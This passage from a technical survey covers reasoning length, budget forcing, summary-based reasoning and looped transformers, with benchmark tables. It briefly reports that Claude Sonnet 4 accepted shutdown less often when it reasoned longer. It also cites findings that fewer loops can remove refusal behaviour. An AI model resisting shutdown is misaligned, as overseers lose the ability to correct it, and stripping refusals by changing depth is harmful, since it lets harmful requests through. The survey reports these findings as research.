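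Tests of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B on difficult problems showed why this might help. Accuracy rose with each episode in solutions with 6 to 10 episodes, but stopped rising and sometimes fell in those with 41 to 45. Stopping earlier and taking a majority vote over several immediate answers worked better, although the model had room to make the same comparison in the long text.

Qu and colleagues then trained and tested two models with 1.5 billion parameters at a limit of 16,000 tokens. The table gives average accuracy, in percent, on five mathematics benchmarks.

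| Starting model | Before training | Answer reward only | With progress reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 44.9 | 46.0 | 47.1 |
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | 54.5 | 55.0 | 55.9 |

The gains are small, though both models had already learned from long reasoning. The progress reward also saved tokens, since training on the answer alone produced a model that needed 1.2 to 1.6 times as many for the same accuracy. A direct penalty on length reduced DeepScaleR's average to 50.8%.

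The evidence past 16,000 tokens is weaker. Qu and colleagues forced the models to continue to 32,000 tokens and found that those trained with the progress reward had the lowest regret per token. But this measure averages over the whole budget, so it can fall while accuracy stays flat. If a model is 20% accurate for its first 8,000 tokens and 40% accurate from then on, its average gap from perfect accuracy falls from 70 points at 16,000 tokens to 65 at 32,000, even though the extra tokens have not improved its answers.

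They also examined DeepScaleR's own training, which began with a limit of 8,000 tokens, later raised to 16,000. During the first phase, performance rose while answers became shorter. When forced to continue to 16,000 tokens, the model from this phase had about the same regret as the model trained further at 16,000. This supports starting with a short limit if the problems are easy enough to finish within it.

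### Forcing the model to continue

Budget forcing controls the length of reasoning by rule, without retraining. If the text reaches a chosen maximum, the program inserts the marker that ends the reasoning, and the model has to answer. To lengthen the reasoning, the program blocks that marker and adds the word "Wait". Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) applied the method in *s1* to a 32-billion-parameter model that they had fine-tuned on 1,000 questions with worked reasoning. Accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 50% to 57%, a gain of about two of the test's 30 problems.

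Adding "Wait" keeps a model from stopping early, but it doesn't teach the model how to use the extra tokens. Setlur and colleagues inserted "Wait" two to eight times and found that this scaled much worse than their own model did without any prompting. When Qu and colleagues forced a 7-billion-parameter model trained only on final answers past its token limit, it stopped improving and lost its advantage over the original model.

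*UniT* (2026) uses the same method to make a model keep editing an image, adding "Let's edit the image" when it would otherwise stop. The training sequences averaged 3.6 rounds and the test runs averaged 4.7. These averages don't show whether the test runs were longer than the longest training sequences, so this is at most a modest extrapolation.

### When longer reasoning lowers accuracy

Longer reasoning can also make answers worse. Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) built tasks to test for this in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*. In one, the prompt mentions an apple and an orange, adds irrelevant statements about probability, and asks how many fruits there are. With little or no reasoning, the models nearly always answered 2. When asked to reason for longer, Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell to between 85% and 90%, while OpenAI's o3 stayed accurate. The models that failed kept returning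 to the irrelevant numbers in their reasoning.

In another task, the models predicted students' grades from their habits. Longer reasoning made Claude Opus 4 rely less on study time, the best predictor, and more on sleep and stress. Adding a few examples with the correct grades largely removed the problem.

Accuracy fell most steeply in tests where the models chose their own length. Gema and colleagues sampled five answers to each question and ranked them from shortest to longest. When the questions included five distracting statements, DeepSeek R1 was right in 70% of the shortest answers and 30% of the longest. Differences in difficulty between questions can't explain this decline, because the ranking compares answers to the same question. But a model that gets confused in one attempt may both write more and get the answer wrong, in which case the length did not cause the error.

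Asking for a particular budget avoids much of this problem, because the experimenter chooses the length and compares averages across all the questions. In that test, Claude Opus 4 still declined, but R1's steep decline did not appear. The instruction could encourage needless reasoning, so Gema and colleagues also told the models that they didn't have to use the whole budget. The Claude models still became less accurate on the fruit questions. On logic puzzles, most models did worse in their longer answers when they chose the length themselves. When they were asked for a particular budget, the results were mixed, and some models improved.

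Standard arithmetic benchmarks showed no such decline, and Gema and colleagues acknowledge that most of their tasks are artificial. The largest requested budget was 16,384 tokens, which may well be within these models' training limits. The results therefore show that more reasoning can be harmful, but not that running past the trained length causes the harm.

Claude Sonnet 4 also did worse on one safety test when it reasoned for longer. The share of its answers that accepted being turned off fell from 60% without reasoning to 47% with long reasoning. For o3, the share rose from 72% to 76%, and trends were flat or noisy on most of the other safety tests.

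Later studies differ in how well they separate the effect of answer length from that of problem difficulty. *Know When to Stop* (2026) reports that accuracy on AIME 2024 falls steadily as answers get longer, but harder problems also produce longer answers. *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026) found that 78% of the naturally long answers it examined were to problems from the two hardest of five levels, so this confounding can be strong.

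*To Think or Not to Think* (2026) instead compares each answer's length with the average length of correct answers to the same question. Length made little difference to accuracy on questions the model almost always or almost never solved. On the others, accuracy was highest near or slightly below that average, and much shorter or much longer answers were correct less often. As in the experiment with five ranked answers, the model chose these lengths itself.

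The effect of a larger token budget also depends on the task. *SLMJury* (2026) tested small models as judges of other models' answers, with either 10 tokens for a verdict or up to 8,192. The larger budget lowered one judge's accuracy on mathematics from 96.0% to 85.5%, because it tended to follow plausible steps in a wrong solution. It raised another judge's accuracy from 71.4% to 94.6% on questions about what a pronoun refers to.

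*The Curse of Helpfulness* (2026) tested models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, on prompts with distracting instructions hidden in them. Reasoning often hurt small models but helped larger ones, so results from small models may overstate the problem in the strongest ones.

### Replacing the text with a summary

The method in *Reasoning Cache* keeps every piece of text within the trained length:

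1. The model reads the problem and the current summary, which is empty at first, and writes up to 16,000 tokens of reasoning.
2. It combines that reasoning and the old summary into a new summary of at most 2,048 tokens.
3. The program discards the reasoning and returns to step 1.

Twelve turns allow about 192,000 tokens of reasoning. Splitting the reasoning into turns makes it more like a looped network, because the summary is a state of limited size and the problem is supplied again at every turn, as with input injection. Attention also takes about a twelfth of the computation it would need for a single text of that length.

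Wu, Qu and colleagues train the model by running it for three turns, picking some of the summaries, and rewarding correct answers written from them. They also save summaries and start later training runs from them, so the model practices on summaries from increasingly late turns. ELO trains optimizers from saved states for the same reason. A second training stage with saved summaries raised accuracy on AIME 2025 by 2.7 points at 16,000 tokens and 9.4 points at 192,000. Without saved summaries, the gain at 192,000 tokens was about 4 points.

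The next table gives scores, in percent, for versions of Qwen3-4B. The HMMT problems are from November 2025, after the release of the starting model. FrontierScience contains expert-written problems in physics, chemistry and biology, whereas the new training used only mathematics. The versions with summaries had 192,000 tokens for HMMT and 256,000 for FrontierScience.

| Version | HMMT | FrontierScience |
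|---|---|---|
| Starting model, one text of 16,000 tokens | 39.8 | 23.3 |
| Ordinary training at 32,000, one text | 48.3 | 21.5 |
| Specialized reasoning model, one text of 81,000 | 62.5 | 25.7 |
| Starting model with summaries | 56.7 | 29.5 |
| Ordinary training at 32,000, with summaries | 60.2 | 33.5 |
| Trained to use summaries | 66.3 | 34.1 |

Much of the gain on HMMT came from the summaries alone, before any new training. With 512,000 tokens, 32 times the limit for one piece of text, the trained model reached nearly 70%, so the last 320,000 tokens added less than four points. The specialized reasoning model still scored higher on AIME 2025, with 81.3% against 74.9%.

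Wu, Qu and colleagues found that extra turns also helped on problems that the starting model had failed in all of 256 attempts. With summaries and 256,000 tokens per attempt, the starting model solved 20% of these problems at least once in 16 attempts, and the trained model solved nearly 35%.

The reward still has a short horizon, because each turn is rewarded only for its own answer. A turn that tests ideas for later use gets nothing if its answer is wrong. An attempt to reward summaries for success in the next turn made the results worse. Under that reward, a good summary scores zero when the problem is too hard to finish in one more turn, so the score is a poor measure of the summary's quality.

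Summaries work less well when the details matter. If a problem requires searching through many possibilities, a short summary may omit some that the model has already tried. Specialized reasoning models also gained less from the method, because they sometimes ignored the summaries or left out key points when writing them.

This evidence is only indirect for long-running agents. Wu, Qu and colleagues placed their model in a program that repeatedly writes, checks and revises solutions. Its accuracy on HMMT rose to 74.6%, compared with 57.5% for the starting model in the same program. They expect summaries to help agents that receive noisy feedback from tools such as a code interpreter, but they tested only mathematics and science.

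Irrelevant material can also fill an agent's context as the agent works. *Lost in the Noise* (2026) repeated the experiment with five ranked answers on several tasks, including customer service with tools. On that task, longer reasoning was associated with better results when the context had no distracting text and worse results when it did. Summaries could help by removing such text, but a longer run also gives them more chances to drop something the agent will need.

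## How many loops to run, and what they are worth

Anyone who deploys a looped model has to decide when to stop looping on each token. They also have to decide whether to loop at all, since the same computation could be used for a longer answer or a larger model.

### Four ways to stop

*Adaptive Depth in Looped Transformers* (Popescu, Sáez de Ocáriz Borde and Liò, 2026) compares four kinds of stopping rule. Each rule ends the run at the first loop t that meets its condition, or at the maximum number of loops if none does.

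| Rule | Condition for stopping |
|---|---|
| Fixed depth | t equals a preset number |
| Confidence | The gap between the two highest-scoring answers is at least γ |
| Convergence | The state or prediction has changed by at most ε since the last loop |
| Learned gate | p_1 + … + p_t is at least α |

In the last row, p_t is the gate's probability of stopping at loop t. In the earlier example of Ouro's gate, these probabilities were 0.1, 0.27, 0.315 and 0.315, so their running totals are 0.1, 0.37, 0.685 and 1. A threshold of 0.5 therefore stops the model at loop three, and a threshold of 0.9 stops it at loop four.

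A fixed depth is simple and predictable, but it gives easy and hard tokens the same computation. Convergence rules adapt to the input by stopping when the change from one loop to the next is small. *Fixed-Point Reasoners* (Movahedi, Milovanović and colleagues, 2026) uses one in a puzzle solver, which then runs longer on harder puzzles. But a small change at one loop doesn't mean little change remains, because a slow drift can continue for many loops. Huang and colleagues count a token in Huginn as settled only if its change per loop stays below 2% for the rest of the observed run. A deployed model can't apply this test without running the loops that stopping early would save.

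Damping causes a similar problem. Some solvers move only a fraction β of the way towards the next state. In the update given in *Reasoning on the Simplex* (2026), the movement is β times the residual, so with β = 0.01 the state barely moves even when it is far from a fixed point. The rule can also keep the model running for longer than it needs to. *Looped Reasoning Finishes Earlier Than You Think* (2026) describes slow oscillations near a solution that delay convergence.

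A state can settle and still decode to a wrong solution. *Flow Reasoning Models* (2026) calls such states "spurious fixed points". Training methods such as STARS make states more likely to settle, which makes convergence easier to detect but does not ensure that the answer is right.

Confidence can mislead in the same way. In *LoopCD*, Yu, So and Park (2026) tracked Huginn's predictions across loops on GSM8K. For most tokens, the top prediction's lead grew steadily. For 10% to 15% of them, the model became confident early and later loops pushed the prediction away from that choice. These hard tokens were often numbers, arithmetic operators or words that begin a new step. Replacing them at random turned 53% of correct solutions into wrong ones, compared with 31% for the easier tokens. A rule that stops when the model is confident is therefore most likely to stop too early on the tokens where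 a mistake does the most harm.

A learned gate has a narrower range. Ouro's gate was trained on at most four loops and cannot select a fifth. It may also stop too late. *When Does Adaptive Halting Win?* (2026) cites work by Olszowiec and colleagues in which most generated tokens reached their final top prediction at the first loop, while Ouro's gate stopped several loops later. Yet in an engineering test cited in the same paper, the gate lowered Ouro's GSM8K score by 7.35 points at a setting that ran about 55% of the loops. Both results can be true, because a written solution can fail at the few tokens that still needed more loops.

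Stopping rules also have overhead. *Depth-adaptive Inference of Looped Language Models via Continuous Depth Batching* (2026) describes a serving system that needs each stopping decision one loop in advance. In that system, Ouro's trained gate could not stop before loop two, and Huginn's convergence rule could not stop before loop three.

### Why learned gates underperform

A gate like Ouro's also weights the training loss at each loop, so a poor result could mean that the gate stopped at the wrong loop or that training produced poor states to choose from. Popescu and colleagues separated these two causes in small looped transformers that run up to six loops to evaluate arithmetic expressions modulo 23 with up to ten operations.

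Some of their models were trained with a gate. Others were trained with fixed loss weights, such as 0.30, 0.21, 0.15, 0.10, 0.07 and 0.17 for the six loops, and a stopping rule was added only after training. The table gives the average number of loops needed to reach a target accuracy with these weights, or with a gate regularised towards them during training.

| Training | Stopping rule | Loops for 95% | Loops for 99% |
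|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed weights | Same depth for every input | 2.50 | 3.50 |
| Fixed weights | Confidence | 1.38 | 1.55 |
| One-layer gate | The gate | 2.80 | Not reached |
| Two-layer gate | The gate | 3.58 | Not reached |

Popescu and colleagues then froze the trained networks and fitted new gates to them. A new gate stopped the network trained with fixed weights early with little loss of accuracy, but on a network trained with a gate, a new gate did no better than the original. The gates could therefore learn when to stop, but training a gate jointly with the network had made the network's intermediate states worse. Fixed weights that favor the first loop too strongly can also do harm, because the later loops then learn less.

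Ouro's gate compares more favorably with simple rules. Popescu and colleagues tested it against the best simple rule for each of six multiple-choice benchmarks at two model sizes, choosing thresholds on separate data. The simple rule was more accurate in five of the twelve comparisons and used fewer loops in seven, but many of the differences were small and came from single runs. The experiment could not test whether Ouro would have learned better states without its gate, which would require retraining it.

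*Do Halting Heads Really Save Compute in Looped Language Models?* (2026) compares a 140-million-parameter model that can stop at any of 16 loops with one trained to run exactly six. The flexible model's prediction error was at least 0.4% higher at every exit threshold tested. If most tokens need about the same depth, training for that depth may be better.

### Training at the depths the model will use

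In *Improving Test-Time Scaling with Adaptive Looped Transformers*, You, Fu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with and without loops. They varied the allowed answer length on AIME problems from 2024 to 2026. Each doubling of computation raised accuracy by 2.1 to 2.3 points in their versions of the looped models Ouro and Huginn, compared with 1.8 points in the model without loops. But the model without loops was still more accurate at equal computation.

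Part of the reason is that many tokens did not need another loop. In the Ouro version, a second pass left the prediction loss almost unchanged for 52% of tokens and raised it for 22%. Adding an exit gate saved computation but didn't close the gap. You et al. point out that they trained their Ouro version only at full depth, so it had not been trained to stop early.

Their own method, TaH2, trains the model and its stopping rule together. After each loop, a small network called the decider scores whether the token should continue, and the token stops if the score is below 0.5. In training, a stopped token still runs one more loop without gradients, to measure how much its loss would have fallen. The decider learns to continue the tokens with the largest gains, as many as it takes to cover 99% of the total gain. The model trains at the depths the decider chooses, just as it will run after training.

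The table shows average accuracy on ten benchmarks and the computation per token relative to the ordinary model.

| Model | Maximum loops | Accuracy | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1 | 37.7% | 1.00× |
| Ouro version, fixed depth | 4 | 36.4% | 3.75× |
| TaH2, fixed depth | 2 | 39.4% | 1.99× |
| TaH2, adaptive | 2 | 40.6% | 1.21× |
| TaH2, adaptive | 8 | 42.5% | 2.37× |

Letting most tokens skip the second loop saved computation and raised accuracy by 1.2 points. But the fixed-depth version of TaH2 already beat the ordinary model by 1.7 points, so much of the improvement came from the rest of the design, which includes input injection. All the models trained on the same data, but TaH2 took more computation to train. With up to two loops, TaH2 also raised average accuracy by 3.2 points at 4 billion parameters and 2.4 points at 8 billion.

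Like Ouro's gate, the decider has a short horizon, because its training target depends only on the gain from the next loop. Once a token's target is to stop, it remains so for all later loops.

### What the last loop leaves unused

A looped model normally predicts each token from its last state and discards the earlier ones. Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding Looped Transformers Better for (Almost) Free*, use the first state as well. Let z_1 and z_R be the scores that the first and last loops give to the possible next tokens. Their method, LoopCD, chooses from

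z_R + ω(z_R − z_1),

where ω sets how far to extend the change made by the loops. (Yu and colleagues had published a similar method under the same name a month earlier.)

Suppose the first loop gives token A a score of 2.0 and token B 1.0, and the last loop gives them 2.1 and 2.0. Ordinary decoding ranks A higher. With ω = 0.3, A scores 2.13 and B scores 2.30, so B ranks higher because its score rose more between the two loops. The method needs no training or extra loops, only one more pass through the output layers.

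LoopCD, with an ω that grows when the top two tokens are close, raised the accuracy of Ouro-2.6B-Thinking from 61.9% to 73.3% on AIME 2024, from 49.6% to 56.9% on AIME 2025 and from 64.1% to 67.3% on OlympiadBench. Each AIME set has only 30 problems, so the smaller gain on OlympiadBench may better predict gains elsewhere. On multiple-choice tests, the average gain was between 0.3 and 1.6 points, and Ouro got worse on one of the seven benchmarks.

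These results suggest that the last loop's prediction doesn't fully use the computation before it. In the smaller Ouro model, the difference from the final prediction fell from 0.71 bits after the first loop to 0.013 bits after the third, so the fourth loop changed the prediction very little. But when two options remained close, the direction of the earlier change still carried information about which was right. On a set of science questions, LoopCD with ω = 0.5 added 6 to 13 points, depending on the model, on the fifth of questions where the model was least confident, and at most 0.4 points on the fifth where it was most confident.

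Running more loops does not have the same effect as LoopCD, which extends the change in the prediction without applying the update rule to states beyond its trained depth. In the tests by Zhu and colleagues, a fifth loop lowered the larger Thinking model's accuracy on OlympiadBench. LoopCD can still extend the change too far. In written answers, ω works best between 0.2 and 0.3, because one badly chosen token affects all the text after it.

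LoopCD can also replace some of the loops. Liu and colleagues halved the loop count in Huginn, Parcae and Looped-Qwen3, an ordinary model with loops added to its middle layers. With LoopCD, they all matched or beat the accuracy they reached without it at full depth on multiple-choice tests, using 22% to 48% less computation. The comparison did not include Ouro or written solutions.

LoopCD contributes less to the Huginn result than it seems, because going from 32 loops to 16 without it lowers the score by only 0.2 points. When both depths use LoopCD with an adaptive ω, running 32 loops still scores about 0.4 points higher than running 16.

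### Whether a loop is worth its computation

If a model has N layers and a loop repeats m of them once, each token takes about (N + m)/N times as much compute. Repeating 8 of 32 layers means 1.25 times the compute for every token, for as long as the model is in use. Sukthanker and Cameron (2026), in *There Is No Free Loop*, propose two tests of whether the extra compute is worthwhile.

The equal-parameter test compares the looped model with an unlooped twin trained on the same data, in the same order, for the same number of updates. This separates the benefit of the loop from the benefit of extra training. If the looped model passes, the equal-FLOP test compares its result with the best result an unlooped model can get with no more floating-point operations, for example by writing a longer answer.

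Sukthanker and Cameron applied the first test to Qwen3.5 models that learned a loop while being fine-tuned into reasoning models. The short fine-tune used 100 million tokens, and the long one used 400 to 464 million. The table shows average accuracy on two mathematics benchmarks for the short fine-tune and on five harder or mixed benchmarks for the other rows.

| Model and training | Twin | Looped |
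|---|---|---|
| 0.8B, short fine-tune | 44.2% | 48.3% |
| 4B, short fine-tune | 82.7% | 82.3% |
| 9B, short fine-tune | 86.5% | 85.9% |
| 4B, long fine-tune | 59.7% | 59.7% |
| 9B, long fine-tune | 67.6% | 66.3% |
| 4B, anchored loop after fine-tuning | 60.3% | 51.0% |

Only the 4.1-point gain in the first row and the 9.3-point loss in the last are statistically significant. The anchored recipe keeps the model's one-pass output close to the original and rewards extra passes that make the right answer more likely, but accuracy fell with every extra pass. The 0.8B loop also passed the equal-FLOP test, by 48.0% to 45.1%.

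The larger models had room to improve on the benchmarks. The unlooped 9B model scored more than 12 points above the 4B model on both AIME sets. From the overall gap between the two sizes, Sukthanker and Cameron estimate that looping the 4B model would need to add about 2.5 points to justify the extra computation. The measured effect was zero, with a margin of error of 1.1 points.

### Giving both models the same help

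The unlooped 0.8B model often repeated itself until it ran out of tokens, and finished only 72% of its GSM8K answers. Budget forcing, which ends the reasoning in time for an answer, raised that to 97%. In the two training runs used for this comparison, average accuracy changed as follows:

| | Without budget forcing | With budget forcing |
|---|---|---|
| Twin | 43.9% | 54.2% |
| Looped | 48.2% | 56.5% |

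The loop would seem to add 12.6 points if only the looped model received budget forcing, and to lower the score by 6 points if only the twin received it. When both models receive it under the same rule, the loop adds 2.3 points, all of them on GSM8K. At the default token limit, this gain was no longer significant when budget forcing reserved 1,024 tokens for the answer instead of 512. The loop's advantage was larger, at 4 points (64.1% to 60.1%), when both models also trained on three times as much data.

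A larger model is a better choice if it fits in memory. On one H100 GPU, the looped 0.8B model took 25.3 milliseconds per token and the unlooped 4B model took 29.2. After the same short fine-tune, the looped model scored 48% and the 4B model scored 83%. The 4B model needs about five times as much memory, so looping makes sense mainly on devices that cannot hold the larger model.

These results apply to loops that models learn late and with little training computation. Huginn and Ouro learned theirs during far longer pretraining, and Prairie and colleagues found that loops can be worth the extra computation in that setting. Sukthanker and Cameron also saw signs that longer training helps. When they continued pretraining the 0.8B model, the looped version reached a lower prediction loss than its twin after about 0.5 billion tokens. After 5 billion, its loss was still higher than that of a twin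 given the same training computation.

TaH2's gains at 4 and 8 billion parameters don't necessarily contradict the results here at 4 and 9 billion, because TaH2 chooses a depth for each token and trained on 3.4 to 16 billion tokens. The loops here ran at a fixed depth at inference and had at most half a billion tokens of post-training. You et al. also found that fixed loops did worse at equal computation.

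### Looping a frozen model

*Training-Free Looped Transformers* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) adds loops to finished models without further training. Simply repeating a block of layers fails badly. In one test, running the block six times lowered average accuracy on 16 tasks by 17.7 points. The later layers had learned to work with the block's output from a single pass.

Their remedy takes K smaller steps in place of one full pass. If g is the block, each step is

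x → x + (g(x) − x)/K.

For example, let g halve its input. Starting from 1, one pass gives 0.5, while four full passes give 0.06. Four small steps give 0.59, which is much closer to the one-pass result. A mismatch remains because the later layers were trained on the result of one large step, just as the neural ODEs of Ott and colleagues adapted to a coarse solver. Chen and colleagues therefore average the small-step result with the original output.

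The largest highlighted gain was 2.64 points, for Qwen3-4B-Instruct on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. Of 45 combinations of model and benchmark, 27 improved by more than 0.3 points, 12 changed by less than that and 6 got worse. The choice of layers mattered a lot. In a 28-layer model, looping the middle four raised average accuracy by 0.55 points, looping six lowered it by 0.82, and looping all 28 lowered it by 27.7.

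Sukthanker and Cameron tested this kind of loop on Qwen3-8B and found no significant gain on GSM8K or MATH-500. The looped 8B model scored 76.6% on MATH-500, while the unlooped 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model scored 80.2% but took a third longer. In another test, a loop added less than one point and increased the running time by a factor of 1.7, while a majority vote over several answers added four to five points. When they trained the 8B model with its loop, its unlooped counterpart improved about as much, and the loop no longer gave an advantage.

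### Checks before deployment

A developer can test the model at each possible depth on hard problems that were not used to choose the depth or the exit threshold. Some should require written solutions, since multiple-choice tests can hide a decline like the one in Ouro's written reasoning. Results for each loop, grouped by difficulty, also show whether poor performance with adaptive stopping comes from the stopping rule or from the model's states.

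Running the same input from different starting states tests whether the answer depends on the path, as the path independence score does for puzzle solvers. Huginn already starts from random noise, so a second run needs only new noise. For a model like Ouro, which starts from the tokens, adding a small disturbance between loops can serve the same purpose. The result is unreliable if the answers differ, but answers that agree may still all be wrong.

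Comparisons of efficiency should use a matched model with the same training and decoding, and should measure time as well as loops. In the arithmetic models of Popescu and colleagues, stopping rules based on confidence cut the average from 6 loops to 1.26 but made the model at most 1.36 times as fast. A rule based on how much the state moved made it slower than running every loop. Perplexity can also be a misleading measure of quality. Sukthanker and Cameron found a loop that lowered the perplexity of a 1.7-billion-parameter model by 17%, but making the original model's predictions less confident lowered it by 27%. The loop reduced accuracy on MATH-500 from 68% to 59%.

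Safety and other behavioral tests need to run at the depth the model will use. *Running Fewer Loops Removes Refusal Behaviour in Recurrent-Depth Language Models* (2026) reports that a model's tendency to refuse harmful requests can depend on its loop count, so a result at full depth may not hold when an operator sets a lower limit. An adaptive model has no single depth to test, so the tests should use the same stopping rule and threshold that the model will use. Le and colleagues recommend reporting that threshold, the maximum depth, how often the rule checks whether to stop, and how much computation the checks take.
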